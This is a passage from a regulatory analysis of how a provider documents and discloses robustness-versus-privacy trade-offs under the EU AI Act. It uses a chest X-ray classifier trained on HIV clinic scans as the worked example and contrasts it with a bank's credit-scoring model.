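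| Patient groups | 84% right on scarred lungs and 93% on others. The first figure comes from only 200 images and could be wrong by 5 points. |
| Reason | Adversarial training would add 4 errors per 100 ordinary images and expose 2,200 patients instead of 1,200 if someone stole the model. Differential privacy gave only 70% accuracy on scarred lungs. |
| Safeguards | Hospitals must keep the signature check on and must not display confidence scores. |
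| Residual risk | Someone who controls a scanner can sign altered images and fool the model on 80% of them. A thief with a copy can identify about 1,200 patients. The provider does not claim that the model is anonymous. |
| Review | Reopen the decision after any retraining, after the theft of a copy, if a new attack exceeds a threshold, or if accuracy on scarred lungs falls below 80% in a larger test. |

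The record is short, but an assessor could disagree with it at specific points. For example, the 5-point uncertainty means the true accuracy on scarred lungs might be 79%, below the provider's own threshold, so the assessor could ask for more images before accepting the record.

The next table shows who would receive each line. "By law" means the AI Act will require the line to be shared once the high-risk rules apply to medical devices, if those devices stay under the rules. "By choice" means the provider should share the line but doesn't have to.

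| Line | Authority and notified body | Hospital | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | By law | By choice | By choice |
| Options | By choice | By choice | No |
| Thresholds | By law, except the date | By choice | No |
| Tests | By law, in full | By law, results only | By choice, main results only |
| Patient groups | By law | By law, where appropriate | By choice |
| Reason | By law | By choice | By choice, in a sentence |
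| Safeguards | By law | By law | By choice, in outline |
| Residual risk | By law | By law, if it arises from how the hospital uses the system | By choice, in outline |
| Review | Partly by law | By choice | No |

Some of these entries are debatable. The clause on trade-offs probably doesn't require the results for rejected versions, but without them the stated reason has no evidence behind it. Annex IV requires a plan for monitoring the system after sale, but not a list of events that would reopen the decision. The hospital's right to the leakage result depends on treating that result as part of the level of cybersecurity, as the draft standard's definition suggests.

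Nothing in the last column is there by law, because the X-ray classifier doesn't appear in the EU register and a device of its class needs no public summary. A voluntary public version could be very short:

> In our tests, this classifier was right on 92% of chest X-rays, and on 84% of those from patients with scarred lungs. Altered images can easily fool the model, so the software accepts only unaltered images from the hospital's own scanners. We trained the model on scans from an HIV clinic. In 1.4% of cases, someone with a staff account and a patient's old scan could confirm that we had trained on that scan, and a thief with a copy of the model could do so in 6%. A notified body has read our full record.

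The clinic's patients would learn more from this statement than from anything the AI Act requires the provider to publish. A cautious provider might leave out the clinic's name or type, because an attacker could use it to work out what membership would reveal. But the patients would then be less likely to realise that the statement was about them.

### What a credit-scoring file would change

The safeguards that helped the X-ray provider wouldn't help the bank much. An applicant who borrows money for a month sends the bank a genuine statement, so it would pass a signature check. Hiding exact scores would also achieve less, because the explanations the bank must give applicants reveal some of the same information. The bank is therefore more likely to face a trade-off between robustness and privacy in the model itself.

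The bank would also need different tests. To test robustness, it should make realistic changes to the inputs that applicants control. The cybersecurity draft doesn't cover such changes well, because it defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", and a borrowed €3,000 is a large change to one figure. The draft's term "model evasion" is broader but still refers to an attack, and a true bank statement is hard to describe as an attack. The bank may have to treat this as a robustness problem and wait for a standard that hasn't been drafted.

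For privacy, the bank should focus on whether the model reveals former customers' incomes, since revealing that someone's data was used in training matters less here than it does for the clinic. Instead of checking accuracy for patients with scarred lungs, the bank could check it for people with short credit histories, whom differential privacy would probably affect most. Its review triggers should include each quarterly retraining and any sharp change in interest rates.

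Since no notified body will read the file, the bank should have people outside the development team approve the thresholds before testing starts and read the leakage results afterwards. If the bank uses the model to calculate capital, it already has independent reviewers who could do both.

The last column of the table showing who receives each line would also change for the bank. The bank's instructions for use go into the EU register, so the public would get the main test results by law, but still not the reason for the trade-off.
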